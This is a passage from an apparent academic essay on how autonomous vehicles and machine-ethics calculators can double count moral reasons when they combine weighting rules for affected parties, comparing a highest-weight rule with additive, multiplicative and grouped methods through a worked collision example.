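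A registry has the same problem if it contains separate rules for children, children on bicycles and children on bicycles near schools. People seldom make this mistake when they list pros and cons. As Maguire and Snedegar point out, someone who likes red toys would not list "red" and "bright red" as two reasons to buy one. But a program applies every rule whose condition fits, unless someone has specified which rules overlap.

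The test requires a judgement about what is morally important, so its results depend on the moral views of whoever uses it. Two designers with different principles can apply it to the same registry and reach different results. Maguire and Snedegar accept this dependence. They think judgements about which reasons overlap are evidence about which moral principles are correct, just as other intuitions about cases are.

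### One ground under two rules

The simplest form of double counting occurs when two weighting rules have the same ground. In the running example, the cyclist has a weight of 1.5 as a vulnerable road user and 1.4 as a child. Suppose the designer can say what each part of these numbers is for:

| Ground | In the weight for vulnerable road users | In the weight for children | Counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
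| Being a person | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Having a fragile body | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Lacking the protection of a car | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |
| Adults' special duty to protect children | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Adding the two weights gives 2.9, which counts both her fragility and her being a person twice. A more careful program might add only the amounts above 1.0 and get 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9, which still counts her fragility twice. If the parts add up, the correct combined weight is the sum of the two weights minus whatever they share, or 1.5 + 1.4 − 1.3 = 1.6. Using only the larger weight gives 1.5, which leaves out the duty to protect children.

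The opposite mistake is undercounting, or leaving something out. The test can help a designer avoid both mistakes if it is applied in both directions. To test the rule for children, the designer can imagine an adult cyclist who is just as fragile and would suffer the same injury. On the figures above, only adults' special duty to protect children would be missing. To test the rule for vulnerable road users, the designer can imagine an equally fragile child inside a car. The car now protects her, but the special duty is unchanged.

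Some grounds cannot be separated in this way. Nobody can be a passenger without being a person, so the passenger's weight of 1.2 must already include the 1.0 she gets for being a person. Similarly, how happy Pearl would be may matter a great deal, but the fact that she would be very happy already includes the fact that she would be happy.

Designers can rarely divide their weights as neatly as in the table. If somebody chose a weight of 1.5 by feel or calculated it from a survey, it may be unclear how much of it is for fragility. Survey respondents who would save a child on a bicycle may be thinking of her small body, her age, or the fact that the car is the dangerous party. The test can then show that two weights overlap, but not by how much.

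### One feature in both weight and harm size

A feature can also be counted twice if it affects both the weight and the size of the harm. The collision formula of Evans and colleagues already contains a constant for how vulnerable each kind of road user is. Suppose the formula gives a harm of 3 for a cyclist and 1 for a passenger with a seat belt after the same change in velocity. If the vehicle gives vulnerable road users a weight of 1.5, the cyclist's weighted harm is 4.5. The cyclist's vulnerability has already tripled the harm, so the weight needs a different justification. One possible justification is that cyclists put other people in less danger than drivers do, and so should bear less of the risk.

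Critics raise the same objection to Kagan's hierarchy, in which more advanced mental capacities make more valuable lives possible and also raise a being's status. Suppose a person's capacities are five times a dog's, and that both welfare and status rise in proportion to capacity. A misfortune that reduces the dog's welfare by 10 units would reduce the person's by 50. If the dog's status is 0.2 and the person's is 1.0, the weighted harms are 2 and 50, so a fivefold difference in capacity becomes a 25-fold difference in moral importance. On these assumptions, if one being's capacities are *k* times another's, its weighted harm is *k*² times as large.

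Squaring a number can be correct when the number measures two separate things. The area of a square room is its side squared because the side gives both the length and the width. Kagan would need to show that mental capacities also matter morally in two separate ways.

*Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, the Rethink Priorities paper on status-adjusted welfare, discusses two readings of Kagan and the philosopher Peter Vallentyne, who holds a similar view. On one reading, a greater capacity for welfare directly raises a being's status. According to the paper, this risks double counting, because a life that contains more good things is already more valuable, and it is unclear why that should give it further value.

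On the other reading, moral status depends on particular capacities, such as self-awareness or abstract thought, which also happen to affect how much welfare a being can have. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* prefers this reading. But this reading only partly answers the objection, because self-awareness might still increase both the harm to a being and the weight given to that harm.

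A defender of Kagan can avoid the problem by basing status and welfare on different features, so that each feature enters the calculation once. For example, welfare might depend on how intensely a being feels pleasure and pain, and status on how far it can govern its own life.

The reply is that it is hard to see why a feature should affect how much a being's pain matters if it doesn't affect what can harm or benefit that being. Some people hold that rationality, being human or being created by God matters in this way. Their view is coherent, but critics find it implausible because it separates a being's status from everything that is good or bad for that being.

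The rejoinder is stronger for some kinds of harm than for others. In McMahan's example, it would be wrong to kill a woman with a bleak future because she still wants to live, so governing one's own life matters apart from its effect on welfare. This is a reason to respect her decision, but it doesn't explain why her toothache should count for more than an equally bad toothache in someone who cannot make such decisions. Extra protection against killing therefore seems easier to defend than a multiplier that applies to every pain.

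The test of holding welfare fixed and removing the mental capacities cannot settle the dispute. It leaves two beings with the same amount at stake, and Kagan and Singer disagree about whether anything important has changed. But a designer can often avoid the problem by counting the whole effect of advanced capacities in the size of the harm, as unitarians do.

### One loss under two parties

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that utilitarian calculations can double count even when every person's preferences have the same weight. According to Hart (1979), in *Utility and Rights*, Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern what a person gets for himself, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. In his example, one person wants a swimming pool for his own use, and some non-swimmers support him. Dworkin called including their support in the calculation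 a form of double counting.

A simple vote shows why this might be unfair. Ann wants a pool, Ben wants a chess room, and there is money for only one. Carl neither swims nor plays chess, but he is fond of Ann and wants her to get the pool. If each preference counts for 1, the pool wins 2 to 1. Ann's and Ben's wishes are equally strong, but Ann gets hers because Carl is fond of her.

Hart replies that in such a case the swimmer's preference and the neighbour's each count only once. Ignoring the neighbour's preference would be "undercounting", which he considers just as bad as double counting. His example of literal double counting is a system that gives a Brahmin or a white man two votes and an Untouchable or a black man one. Giving everyone a single vote would remove that wrong. Hart also mentions the 1967 reform of the English law against homosexuality, where the support of liberal heterosexuals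 may have decided the outcome. He does not think the defeated side could complain that counting this support treated them as less than equals.

Hart is right that counting Carl does not give Ann two votes, but whether it counts one reason twice depends on why Carl supports her. If he has no stake and merely thinks the pool would be good for Ann, his support repeats a reason already in the total. If his own life would go better because he enjoys seeing her happy, his enjoyment is a further benefit. When we apply the test and remove Carl, we lose a benefit only in the second case, because in the first he contributed only an opinion.

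Hostile preferences raise a different problem. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy illustrates Dworkin's view by saying that a person's wish to be rich should count, but his wish that somebody else be poor should not. Hart points out that a hostile wish does not repeat anybody else's preference, so if it is objectionable, the reason must be its content.

Dworkin gives a reason of this kind when he defends a right to moral independence. Under this right, nobody should suffer a disadvantage just because others think his way of life is ignoble or wrong. Dworkin also admits that motives are hard to separate. Someone who objects to pornographic posters may dislike the sight of them, worry about her children and disapprove of the people who buy pornography. The words people use for motives are too imprecise to show how much of her objection is disapproval. Weights from public surveys could reflect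 the same mixture of motives.

A machine that adds up harms can avoid some of these difficulties, because it needs information only about who would end up worse off. A stranger who thinks that the vehicle should spare the child is not an affected party. The child's father is, because he would suffer for months if she were badly injured. Her injury would cause his distress, but the two are separate losses, because the same injury to a child with no living relatives would cause no such distress.

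Double counting occurs if the victim's weight already includes the family's loss and the family members are also counted separately. Suppose a designer gives parents of young children a weight of 1.3 because other people depend on them. An accident causes a mother a harm of 10, and the registry also lists her two children, who each suffer a harm of 2. The total is 1.3 × 10 + 2 + 2 = 17. The family's loss adds 3 through the mother's weight and 4 through the children's own entries, so it counts as 7 instead of 4.

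Separate entries are usually better than a higher weight. The weight of 1.3 would be the same for a mother of one as for a mother of five. It would also raise the score for a mother's bruise that had no effect on her children. A weight might still be useful as an estimate when a hospital's software has no information about a patient's children except that they exist. In that case, the children should not also have their own entries.

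Counting each relative's grief once can still seem unfair. If two people face the same injury, the one with the larger family has the higher total, just as Ann gets her pool because Carl likes her. A designer who thinks everyone's life should count equally could therefore leave grief out. That would be a decision about equality rather than a correction for double counting, because the grief is a real loss that nothing else in the total repeats.

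Groups cause a similar problem, as with the nurse who is listed both as an individual and as part of a hospital. Suppose a fire destroys a village hall and each of the 40 villagers suffers a harm of 0.5, for a total of 20. If the machine also lists "the village" with a harm of 20, the total doubles although nobody has lost anything more. A separate entry makes sense only for a loss that the villagers' own losses don't already include. Someone who thinks that a local tradition matters for its own sake could add an entry for the tradition, but that entry should not include the villagers' sadness at losing it.

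### One difference entered as a loss and a gain

The designer of the amateur ethics calculator noticed another kind of double counting, which comes from comparing options. If a program is choosing between rescuing a man and doing nothing, it could count a life saved in favor of the rescue or a life lost against doing nothing. If it does both, it counts the same difference twice.

Let *V* be the value of the man's life and *c* the harm that the rescue would do to other people. The three methods give these results, where a higher score is better:

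| Method | Rescue | Do nothing | Advantage of the rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the life as a gain | *V* − *c* | 0 | *V* − *c* |
| Enter the life as a loss | −*c* | −*V* | *V* − *c* |
| Enter both | *V* − *c* | −*V* | 2*V* − *c* |

If *V* is 10 and *c* is 15, the rescue does more harm than good. Either correct method puts it 5 points behind doing nothing, but using both at once puts it 5 points ahead.

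The designer first solved the problem by scoring "do nothing" as zero and measuring the other options against it, as in the first row. In January 2024 the designer replaced this with new lists of gains and losses, in which no gain is simply the absence of a loss. Doing nothing then had its own gains and losses.

Both methods rank the options the same way, but the newer one seems better for a vehicle. An engineer checking the vehicle's records should be able to see whom it would hit by holding its course. If holding course always scores zero, that harm appears only as a gain for the other options, and a program that counted only harms would miss it.

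Entering differences twice does not always change the decision. With every weight at 1.0, the scores in the running example are 4 for braking, 3 for swerving left and 6 for swerving right. If the vehicle also subtracted from each score all the harms that the action avoids, the scores would be 4 − 9 = −5, 3 − 10 = −7 and 6 − 7 = −1. The gaps between the scores would double, but swerving left would still have the lowest score.

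The decision can change if only some harms appear twice. Suppose the program subtracts 3 from braking and from swerving right because they save the child, but subtracts nothing for saving the passenger, the dog or the owner. Braking then scores 1 and the other two options score 3, so the vehicle brakes. A programmer could easily make this error by adding "saves a child" to a list of good outcomes.

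Some designers enter a harm twice on purpose, as Richens and colleagues do when they subtract λ*h* from a utility that the harm has already lowered. We can test whether this is double counting by comparing the harm with an illness, unrelated to the machine, that leaves the person just as badly off. Someone who sees a moral difference between the two believes that causing harm is bad over and above its result, which justifies subtracting λ*h* separately. Someone who cares only about results should set λ to zero, because λ*h* would count the same result again.

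### Auditing the running example

A designer can now check each weight in the running example against the rest of the calculation. The audit below assumes that the crash software predicts injuries from each person's body size and exposure, and that the guide dog's extra weight stands for what its owner would lose.

| Affected party | Original weights | What the audit finds | Audited weight |
|---|---|---|---|
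| Passenger | person 1.0; passenger 1.2 | Nothing else in the calculation includes the promise to protect her | 1.2 |
| Child on a bicycle | person 1.0; vulnerable road user 1.5; child 1.4 | Her harm size of 3 already includes her fragility | 1.0 |
| Guide dog | sentient animal 0.3; assistance animal 0.8 | Its owner's loss has a row of its own | 0.3 |
| Dog's owner | person 1.0 | There is no overlap | 1.0 |

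The audit changes the decision under the highest-weight rule, since swerving right now has the lowest score instead of swerving left.

The dog's weight of 0.8 was a poor way to represent the owner's loss even before the owner had her own row. It raises the dog's weighted harm by 2.5, from 1.5 to 4.0, although the owner loses only 1. The increase also depends on how badly the dog suffers, so a painless injury that ended its working life would add nothing to the score, even though the owner would lose just as much help.

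The passenger keeps her weight after the test because this vehicle's operator made her a promise, which it would not have made if she had suffered the same injury in somebody else's car. The audit shows only that the weight does not repeat something else, not that a promise justifies a weight of 1.2 or any extra weight at all. If the software already excluded dangerous manoeuvres because of the same promise, the weight might count that promise twice.

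Several of the other results are open to dispute. Someone might defend the dog's higher weight on Warren's principle that animals living in human communities have a stronger claim on people. The owner's loss does not include that claim, so counting both would not be double counting. But pet dogs live in human communities too, so the designer would have to extend the rule to them.

The dog's remaining weight of 0.3 is also questionable. The harm of 5 is already on the human scale, so if the designer chose 0.3 because dogs have simpler minds, the weight counts that fact twice, as a welfare range would. A unitarian would use 1.0 instead. Someone who agrees with Kagan would keep a weight below 1.0, but would need to base it on something the harm size doesn't already reflect.

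For the child, the main question is whether childhood matters for reasons other than fragility. Many of the reasons people give, such as the years she could lose or the effects of a serious injury on her education and development, belong in the harm size. If the estimate of 3 leaves these out, the designer should correct the estimate rather than raise her weight, because a higher weight would also increase the score for a grazed knee that heals in a week.

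Other reasons do not depend on how badly she is hurt. Adults may have a special duty to protect children, who did not choose to live among fast cars and cannot be expected to judge traffic well. One test is to compare her with an adult cyclist who would suffer the same harm, including all its later effects. Someone who thinks that hitting the child would still be worse has a separate reason to give her extra weight. With the figures used earlier, that weight would be 1.1 rather than 1.4, because the 1.4 also included her fragility.

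The audit also depends on whether the crash software accounts for the child's fragility. If its makers developed it using only accidents involving adults, it may predict the injury an adult would suffer. Removing the weights of 1.5 and 1.4 would then leave her fragility out of the calculation entirely. Better injury data would solve the problem, and until the designer has it, one of the two weights could serve as a rough correction.

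## Why use only the highest weight that applies?

To audit the weights in the running example, the designer had to know what each one was for. A designer who doesn't know this can still use the highest-weight rule, which takes the largest number that fits a party. If *R*(*p*) is the set of rules that fit party *p*, and *v*(*r*) is the number that rule *r* gives, then the party's weight is

*w*(*p*) = max { *v*(*r*) : *r* is in *R*(*p*) }

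An empty set has no largest member, so the registry also needs a default weight for parties that no rule fits. With the original weights, the running example comes out like this:

| Candidate action | Weighted harms | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | Passenger: 1.2 × 4 = 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Swerve left | Child: 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Swerve right | Dog: 0.8 × 5 = 4.0; owner: 1.0 × 1 = 1.0 | 5.0 |

Swerving left has the lowest total, so the vehicle hits the child.

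The highest-weight rule selects one weight for each party from the rules that fit that party. It does not require the machine to consider only the party who would fare worst. Evans and colleagues describe a contractarian rule that comes close to that, in which the vehicle minimises the largest expected harm to any road user, as long as the expected harms to the others stay below a danger threshold. A designer can adopt either rule without the other. Suppose the vehicle set its weights as in the table but then chose the action whose largest single weighted harm was lowest. It would no longer add the owner's loss to the dog's, so swerving right would count as 4.0 and the vehicle would hit the dog.

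### The argument from overlap

The main argument for the highest-weight rule has four steps:

1. Weighting rules that fit the same party often share grounds.
2. The designer usually cannot tell how much they share.
3. The rule with the highest weight already covers the grounds of the weaker rules.
4. So a machine that uses only the highest weight takes every ground into account without counting any of them twice.

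Step 1 is plausible. Maguire and Snedegar mention a similar problem with advice, where two people may both recommend a film because of the same review. The rules for children and for vulnerable road users could have the same problem if their designers used the same injury statistics. But some rules share very little. If the passenger were a child, for example, the operator's promise to protect its passengers would have nothing to do with adults' duty to protect children.

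Step 2 is often true, but not knowing the overlap doesn't in itself favour the highest weight. Suppose every person starts at 1.0, and the child's two special rules add 0.5 and 0.4. Her correct weight is then between 1.5, if the larger amount includes all of the smaller one, and 1.9, if the two don't overlap. The highest-weight rule always picks the bottom of this range. A designer who knew nothing else could pick the middle, 1.7, which is wrong by at most 0.2, while 1.5 could be wrong by 0.4.

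Only the ratios between weights matter, so giving the child too little weight has the same effect as giving everybody else too much. The lower figure is therefore not the cautious one. With a weight of 1.7, she would contribute 5.1, and the vehicle would brake instead of hitting her.

The lower figure is easier to defend when a registry contains many similar rules. Ten rules that each add 0.5 are compatible with any weight from 1.5 to 6.0. If the ten rules are several programmers' descriptions of the same danger, 1.5 is about right and the middle of the range is much too high.

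Step 3 holds when the rules are nested. The passenger's 1.2 already includes the 1.0 for being a person, so the highest weight is correct for her. The same is true of rules for children, children on bicycles and children on bicycles near schools, if each narrower rule's weight includes the broader rule's weight.

The rules that apply to the child are not nested. On the breakdown given earlier, adults' special duty to protect children adds 0.1 that the rule for vulnerable road users leaves out, so her correct weight would be 1.6. Swerving left would then score 1.6 × 3 = 4.8, the same as braking. Leaving out the duty makes swerving score lower than braking, so the vehicle would swerve and hit her. A higher weight also doesn't show that a rule covers more grounds, since one strong ground can outweigh three weak ones without including any of them.

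The part of the conclusion about double counting is true even if step 3 is false, because only one weight enters the calculation for each party. But a machine that gave everybody a weight of 1.0 would also avoid double counting. The highest-weight rule is better than that only if it also preserves most of what matters, which depends on step 3. The argument is good for registries full of nested or nearly identical rules, but weak for rules with different grounds.

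### Formal properties

The rule also has mathematical properties that make a registry easier to maintain, even where the argument from overlap fails. The table shows how two changes to the rule book would affect the child's weight under three methods.

| Rule book | Highest weight | Add the amounts above 1.0 | Multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| The rule for children appears twice | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.94 |
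| Two rules of 1.5, "cyclist" and "not inside a vehicle", replace "vulnerable road user" | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.15 |

Repeating a rule doesn't change the result, because the largest of 1.5, 1.4 and 1.4 is still 1.5. This is useful when several people maintain a registry and nobody remembers every entry.

Splitting a category cannot raise a party's weight either, as long as none of the new rules has a larger number than the old one. A group therefore can't gain extra protection just by getting more descriptions of itself into the registry. But splitting can lower a weight. Suppose the designer replaces the 1.5 rule for vulnerable road users with two rules that divide the extra 0.5 between them, 1.3 for fragility and 1.2 for people without the protection of a car. The child's highest weight then falls from 1.5 to the 1.4 for being a child, although nobody has changed their mind about how much any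 ground matters. To use the rule well, a designer has to keep grounds that belong together in one entry.

When the machine uses only the highest weight that applies, the order in which it checks the rules doesn't matter. If the weights are 1.5 and 1.4, it uses 1.5 whichever it finds first. Order also doesn't matter if the machine only adds or only multiplies, but it does if the machine mixes the two. Starting from 1.0, adding 0.4 and then multiplying by 1.5 gives 2.1, while multiplying first and then adding gives 1.9.

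Each party's weight is one of the numbers in the rule book, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The weights in the running example go from 0.3 to 1.5, so a harm to one party can count at most five times as much as an equal harm to another. A regulator could check this by reading the rule book. If the machine multiplied the weights instead, a party that fitted ten rules of 1.5 would have a weight of about 58, which nobody could see from any single entry.

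Finally, an engineer can explain any party's weight by naming one rule. The child's weight is 1.5 because she is a vulnerable road user, so it would be the same if the camera failed to recognise that she was a child. To explain why the vehicle hit her, the engineer would also need the size of each harm and the other three parties' weights, each of which comes from one rule.

### Similar methods

No published machine-ethics system seems to use only the highest weight when several rules apply to a party, though a manufacturer may do so without having published it. The four functions that Alcaraz and colleagues tested all combine the applicable amplifiers. *Towards an Ethics Calculator for Use by an AGI* avoids double counting by editing its lists of gains and losses.

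An earlier version of the valence theory avoids the problem by giving each combination of features a single class. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) give an example in which three age groups and two roles make six classes. Young pedestrians rank first, followed by old pedestrians, young vehicle passengers, old vehicle passengers, adult pedestrians and adult vehicle passengers. Nobody belongs to two classes, so the car never has to choose between two weights for one person.

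Their system does use a maximum over people. Under a setting called "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the road user in the highest class unless this puts its own passengers at severe risk. In one simulation, the car can hit a wall, another car or a young pedestrian, who is in the highest class. At 7.5 metres per second, it hits the wall. At 15 metres per second, all three collisions count as severe, so the car protects its passengers and hits the pedestrian.

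The closest formal precedent comes from argumentation theory, which studies which arguments to accept when some of them attack others. *Inferring Attack Relations for Gradual Semantics* (2022) discusses several methods for scoring an argument. In the "weighted max-based" method, the score depends on the argument's initial weight and its strongest attacker, not on how many attackers it has, whereas in the "weighted card-based" method the number of attackers matters most.

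No method can always give priority to both the strength of an argument's attackers and their number. *Some Supplementaries to The Counting Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2015) states the two principles as axioms and notes that they are incompatible. Suppose argument A has one strong attacker and argument B has two weak ones. A ranks higher if number takes priority, because it has fewer attackers, but B ranks higher if strength does, because its attackers are weaker. *A Comparative Study of Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2016) suggests that such axioms can be justified in some situations but are hardly general. The same is probably true of weighting rules, since one strong ground sometimes matters more than two weak ones and sometimes doesn't.

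### Objections

An obvious objection is that a second, independent ground for extra weight makes no difference. Suppose the vehicle must hit either a child or an adult, both on bicycles, and either would suffer a harm of 3. Both have a weight of 1.5, so the two options count as equally bad. A designer who included a rule for children presumably thought that childhood mattered, but that rule has no effect when the child is riding a bicycle.

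The designer can fix this by adding a rule for the combination, such as a weight of 1.6 for a child on a bicycle. The machine then picks 1.6 as the highest weight. But to set that number, the designer still has to decide how the two grounds combine. The number of combinations also grows quickly as the designer adds features.

Another possible fix is to break ties with the second-highest weight. Evans and colleagues do something similar in the 2020 paper when they compare groups of people. A car with a young and an old passenger ranks above a car with a young and an adult passenger, because the young passengers tie and old passengers rank above adults. A weighting rule with this tie-breaker would protect the child in a choice between her and the adult cyclist. It would not help if the adult's weight were 1.51, since there would be no tie to break.

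A second worry is that one badly set rule can override all the others that apply to a party. If a programmer types 15 instead of 1.5 for cyclists, every cyclist gets a weight of 15. A number that is far too low usually does less damage, because the party's weight falls only to the next highest number that applies. If the programmer types 0.15 instead of 1.5, an adult cyclist's weight drops from 1.5 to 1.0 and a child cyclist's from 1.5 to 1.4.

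Combining weights does not necessarily solve this problem. Multiplying the mistaken 15 by the child's 1.4 gives 21, which is even worse. The median of 1.0, 1.4 and 15 is 1.4, so using the median would be safer, but it would also ignore an unusually high weight that was correct. The highest-weight rule at least makes the error easy to find, because any explanation of the cyclist's weight would include the faulty entry. A reviewer could also start by checking the largest numbers in the registry.

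The highest-weight rule also prevents one weighting rule from reducing a weight that another has given. Suppose a man deliberately runs in front of the vehicle because he knows it will stop, and the designer adds a rule that gives such people a weight of 0.5. The rule for persons still applies to him, so his weight stays at 1.0.

Some published methods do lower weights in such cases. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) gives less weight to the risk that road users face when they are responsible for it. The planner checks whether they are following the traffic rules by calculating where each could legally get to. It also takes into account that pedestrians and cyclists, who are lighter and slower than cars, bring much less risk to traffic. *Developing a Calculable Conscience for AI* proposes an equation in which the weight of violating someone's right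 to life depends partly on how negligent or blameworthy those involved are.

A designer can keep the highest-weight rule and write exceptions into the conditions, so that the rule for persons does not apply to someone who deliberately causes a collision. This is fragile, because the designer has to add the exception to every rule that might apply to the person who causes the collision. If one rule lacks the exception, that person gets the rule's full weight.

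It seems better to choose the highest weight first and then apply any reduction separately. A deliberate aggressor with a highest weight of 1.5 and a reduction factor of 0.5 would have a final weight of 0.75. If several overlapping reductions apply to the aggressor, the machine could use only the strongest, for the same reason that it uses only the highest weight. This makes the method partly a combination rule, because both the weight and the reduction affect the result. Two numbers also affect the result in the model of Alcaraz and colleagues when one fact weakens another.

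Some designers will not want such reductions. In the 2020 paper, Evans and colleagues discuss Noah Goodall's example of a car that must hit either a motorcyclist wearing a helmet or one without a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet probably causes less harm, but it gives riders a reason not to wear helmets. Hitting the rider without one seems to punish him for breaking the law. A designer who thinks a car should not punish anybody may see the lack of reductions as an advantage.

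### The upward bias

A statistical objection applies when the weights are uncertain estimates. Suppose several rules estimate the same correct weight, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. The largest of them will usually be one that is too high. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the highest weight is too high on average by the following amounts:

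| Number of rules | Average excess in standard deviations | Average highest weight if the correct weight is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.57 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.63 |

The result for two rules follows from the fact that the larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average has no bias, and the mean gap between two such estimates is 2/√π ≈ 1.13 standard deviations. The larger estimate is therefore too high by half of this on average, or about 0.56 standard deviations.

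The bias gives a larger boost to parties that fit more rules, so the number of rules affects the result. It would matter less if it raised everybody's weight in the same proportion. If designers have written five rules about children and one about adults, children will tend to get higher weights even if all six rules are estimates of the same number. Copying a rule still changes nothing, because the copy has the same error, but adding new estimates creates the bias.

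When several rules estimate the same weight, averaging them would remove the bias. With three rules, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.12. But averaging is a mistake when one rule includes another. It would reduce the passenger's weight from 1.2 to 1.1 by averaging it with the 1.0 she gets for being a person.

The figures in the table are also too high for many real registries. If one designer sets all the weights by feel, the errors will probably be similar, and a correlation of 0.75 between them would halve the bias. The bias also shrinks if the correct weights are far apart, because the same rule then nearly always gives the highest weight. It does not arise for a weight that somebody has decided on, such as one a manufacturer promised its passengers in a contract, because that weight is not an estimate.

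The highest weight therefore tends to be too low when the rules have separate grounds, and too high when they are uncertain estimates of the same thing. A designer cannot assume that these errors will cancel out, because their sizes depend on different facts about the registry.

### Overlap outside the weighting rules

Even a perfect choice among the weights that fit a party would leave some double counting in place. The highest-weight rule gives these totals for the running example before and after the audit:

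| Weights | Brake | Swerve left | Swerve right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | Hit the child |
| Audited | 4.8 | 3.0 | 2.5 | Hit the dog |

The audit lowered the child's weight because her harm size already included her fragility, and it lowered the dog's weight because its owner's loss had a separate entry. The highest-weight rule could not have prevented either case of double counting, because it only compares one party's weights with each other, not with harm sizes or other parties' losses.

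After the audit, only the passenger still has two weights, 1.0 and 1.2. Taking the higher one, multiplying them, or adding the amounts above 1.0 all give her 1.2, so the choice of method makes no difference in this example. It would matter again if the designer restored the extra 0.1 for the duty to protect children and the child also fitted another rule with a separate ground.

An audit can also go out of date. In the 2020 paper, Evans and colleagues point out that age could affect both a person's valence and the estimate of harm, because older people are more likely to be injured or killed in a collision. The pedestrian injury data they use do not account for age, so a higher weight for old pedestrians could partly make up for the omission. If engineers later added age to the injury model, the same weight would double count age, even with no change to the registry.

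## When should several weights be combined?

When two rules have nothing in common, a machine that uses only the higher weight ignores something that matters. In *How Do Reasons Accrue?*, Nair imagines a cinema and a restaurant on the far side of a bridge with a $25 toll. Suppose the toll is a reason of strength 25 not to cross, while the film is a reason of strength 20 to cross and the restaurant a reason of strength 15. Neither attraction alone is worth the toll, but their combined strength is 35, so the driver should cross. If she counted only the stronger attraction, she would compare 20 with 25 and stay at home.

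The same can happen in the running example. Braking scores 4.8, while one of the child's special rules gives her a weighted harm of 4.5 and the other gives 4.2, so neither rule alone would make the vehicle brake. If the two rules had separate grounds and both counted, her weighted harm would be 1.9 × 3 = 5.7, and the vehicle would brake.

A method that ignores an independent ground also treats unlike parties alike, as the highest-weight rule does with a child cyclist and an adult cyclist. To use this argument, a designer has to know that the grounds are independent. Someone who agrees with Warren could reply that further grounds make no difference once a being has full moral status, but that reply applies only to grounds of status. The operator's promise to the passenger doesn't raise her status, so it can be an extra reason to protect her even if her status is already full. The argument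 also doesn't determine how much more weight the party with two grounds should get.

### Formulas for combining weights

Let *v*₁ to *v*ₖ be the numbers that the rules give to one party. The simplest method adds them all:

*w* = *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₖ

The passenger then has a weight of 2.2, the child 3.9 and the dog 1.1. The child's weight counts being a person three times. The dog's owner fits only one rule, so her weight is lower than her dog's.

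A more careful method starts from a baseline *b*, the weight for the party's basic kind, and adds only the increments above it:

*w* = *b* + (*v*₁ − *b*) + … + (*v*ₖ − *b*)

The baseline is 1.0 for people and 0.3 for animals, so the child gets 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 and the dog gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Being a person now counts once, but the child's fragility still counts twice, so her total is higher than the 1.6 that the earlier breakdown supports.

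A designer who worries about large totals can stop the sum at a cap *c*:

*w* = min(*c*, *b* + (*v*₁ − *b*) + … + (*v*ₖ − *b*))

In the running example, the vehicle hits the child if the cap is below 1.6 and brakes if it is above 1.6, so somebody has to justify exactly where the cap is set. A cap also brings back the original problem for anyone who reaches it, since further grounds then make no difference.

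Multiplying the raw weights gives the child 1.0 × 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1 and the dog 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The rule for assistance animals is meant to protect the dog, but because its weight is below 1, multiplying by it leaves the dog with less weight than a stray. The result also depends on the unit. Writing every weight ten times as large should change nothing, but the dog's weight would then be 3 × 8 = 24, more than its owner's 10.

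Multiplying each rule's ratio to the baseline solves both problems:

*w* = *b* × (*v*₁/*b*) × … × (*v*ₖ/*b*)

The dog's weight is now 0.3 × (0.3/0.3) × (0.8/0.3) = 0.8, and the child's is still 2.1. The main fault of this method is that weights can grow quickly, especially from a low baseline. If a rule giving trained animals 0.6 also applied to the dog, its weight would double to 1.6, more than its owner's, even though no rule gives an animal more than 0.8.

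For weights between 0 and 1, a designer can use the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events happens:

*w* = 1 − (1 − *v*₁) × … × (1 − *v*ₖ)

The dog gets a weight of 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86. Each new ground closes part of the remaining gap to 1, so the weight never exceeds 1. But some weights in the running example are above 1, so the designer has to scale all the weights down first, and how much they are scaled down affects the decision. If the designer halves every weight, the vehicle hits the child. Dividing every weight by three gives scores of 2.40 for braking, 2.47 for swerving left and 2.03 for swerving right, so the vehicle hits the dog.

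The last method sorts related rules into groups. It takes the largest increment in each group, *m*, and adds these across the *g* groups:

*w* = *b* + *m*₁ + … + *m*_g

The child's weight is 1.5 if the rules for children and vulnerable road users are in one group, and 1.9 if they are in different groups. The method works better when each rule covers a single ground for extra weight instead of a kind of person. A registry might then contain two rules that each add 0.3 to the baseline for having a fragile body, one that adds 0.2 for lacking the protection of a car, and one that adds 0.1 for adults' duty to children. With the two fragility rules in the same group, only one of them counts, so the child's weight would be 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.6, which is correct.

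With the original weights, the methods give these totals:

| Method | Brake | Swerve left | Swerve right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add full weights | 8.8 | 11.7 | 6.5 | Hit the dog |
| Add increments | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.0 | Brake |
| Add increments up to a cap of 1.5 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | Hit the child |
| Multiply raw weights | 4.8 | 6.3 | 2.2 | Hit the dog |
| Multiply ratios to the baseline | 4.8 | 6.3 | 5.0 | Brake |
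| One minus the product, with every weight halved | 3.20 | 2.89 | 2.95 | Hit the child |
| Highest in each group, with the child's two special rules together | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | Hit the child |

Designers could therefore agree on every harm and every weighting rule and still build vehicles that injure different victims. The methods also differ in how they respond to changes in the registry:

| Method | A repeated rule | An independent ground for protection | Upper limit | Information needed |
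|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add full weights | Adds its full number again | Raises the weight too much | None | The weights |
| Add increments | Adds its increment again | Raises the weight by its increment | None | A baseline for each kind of party |
| Add up to a cap | Raises the weight until the cap | Raises the weight until the cap | The cap | Baselines and a justified cap |
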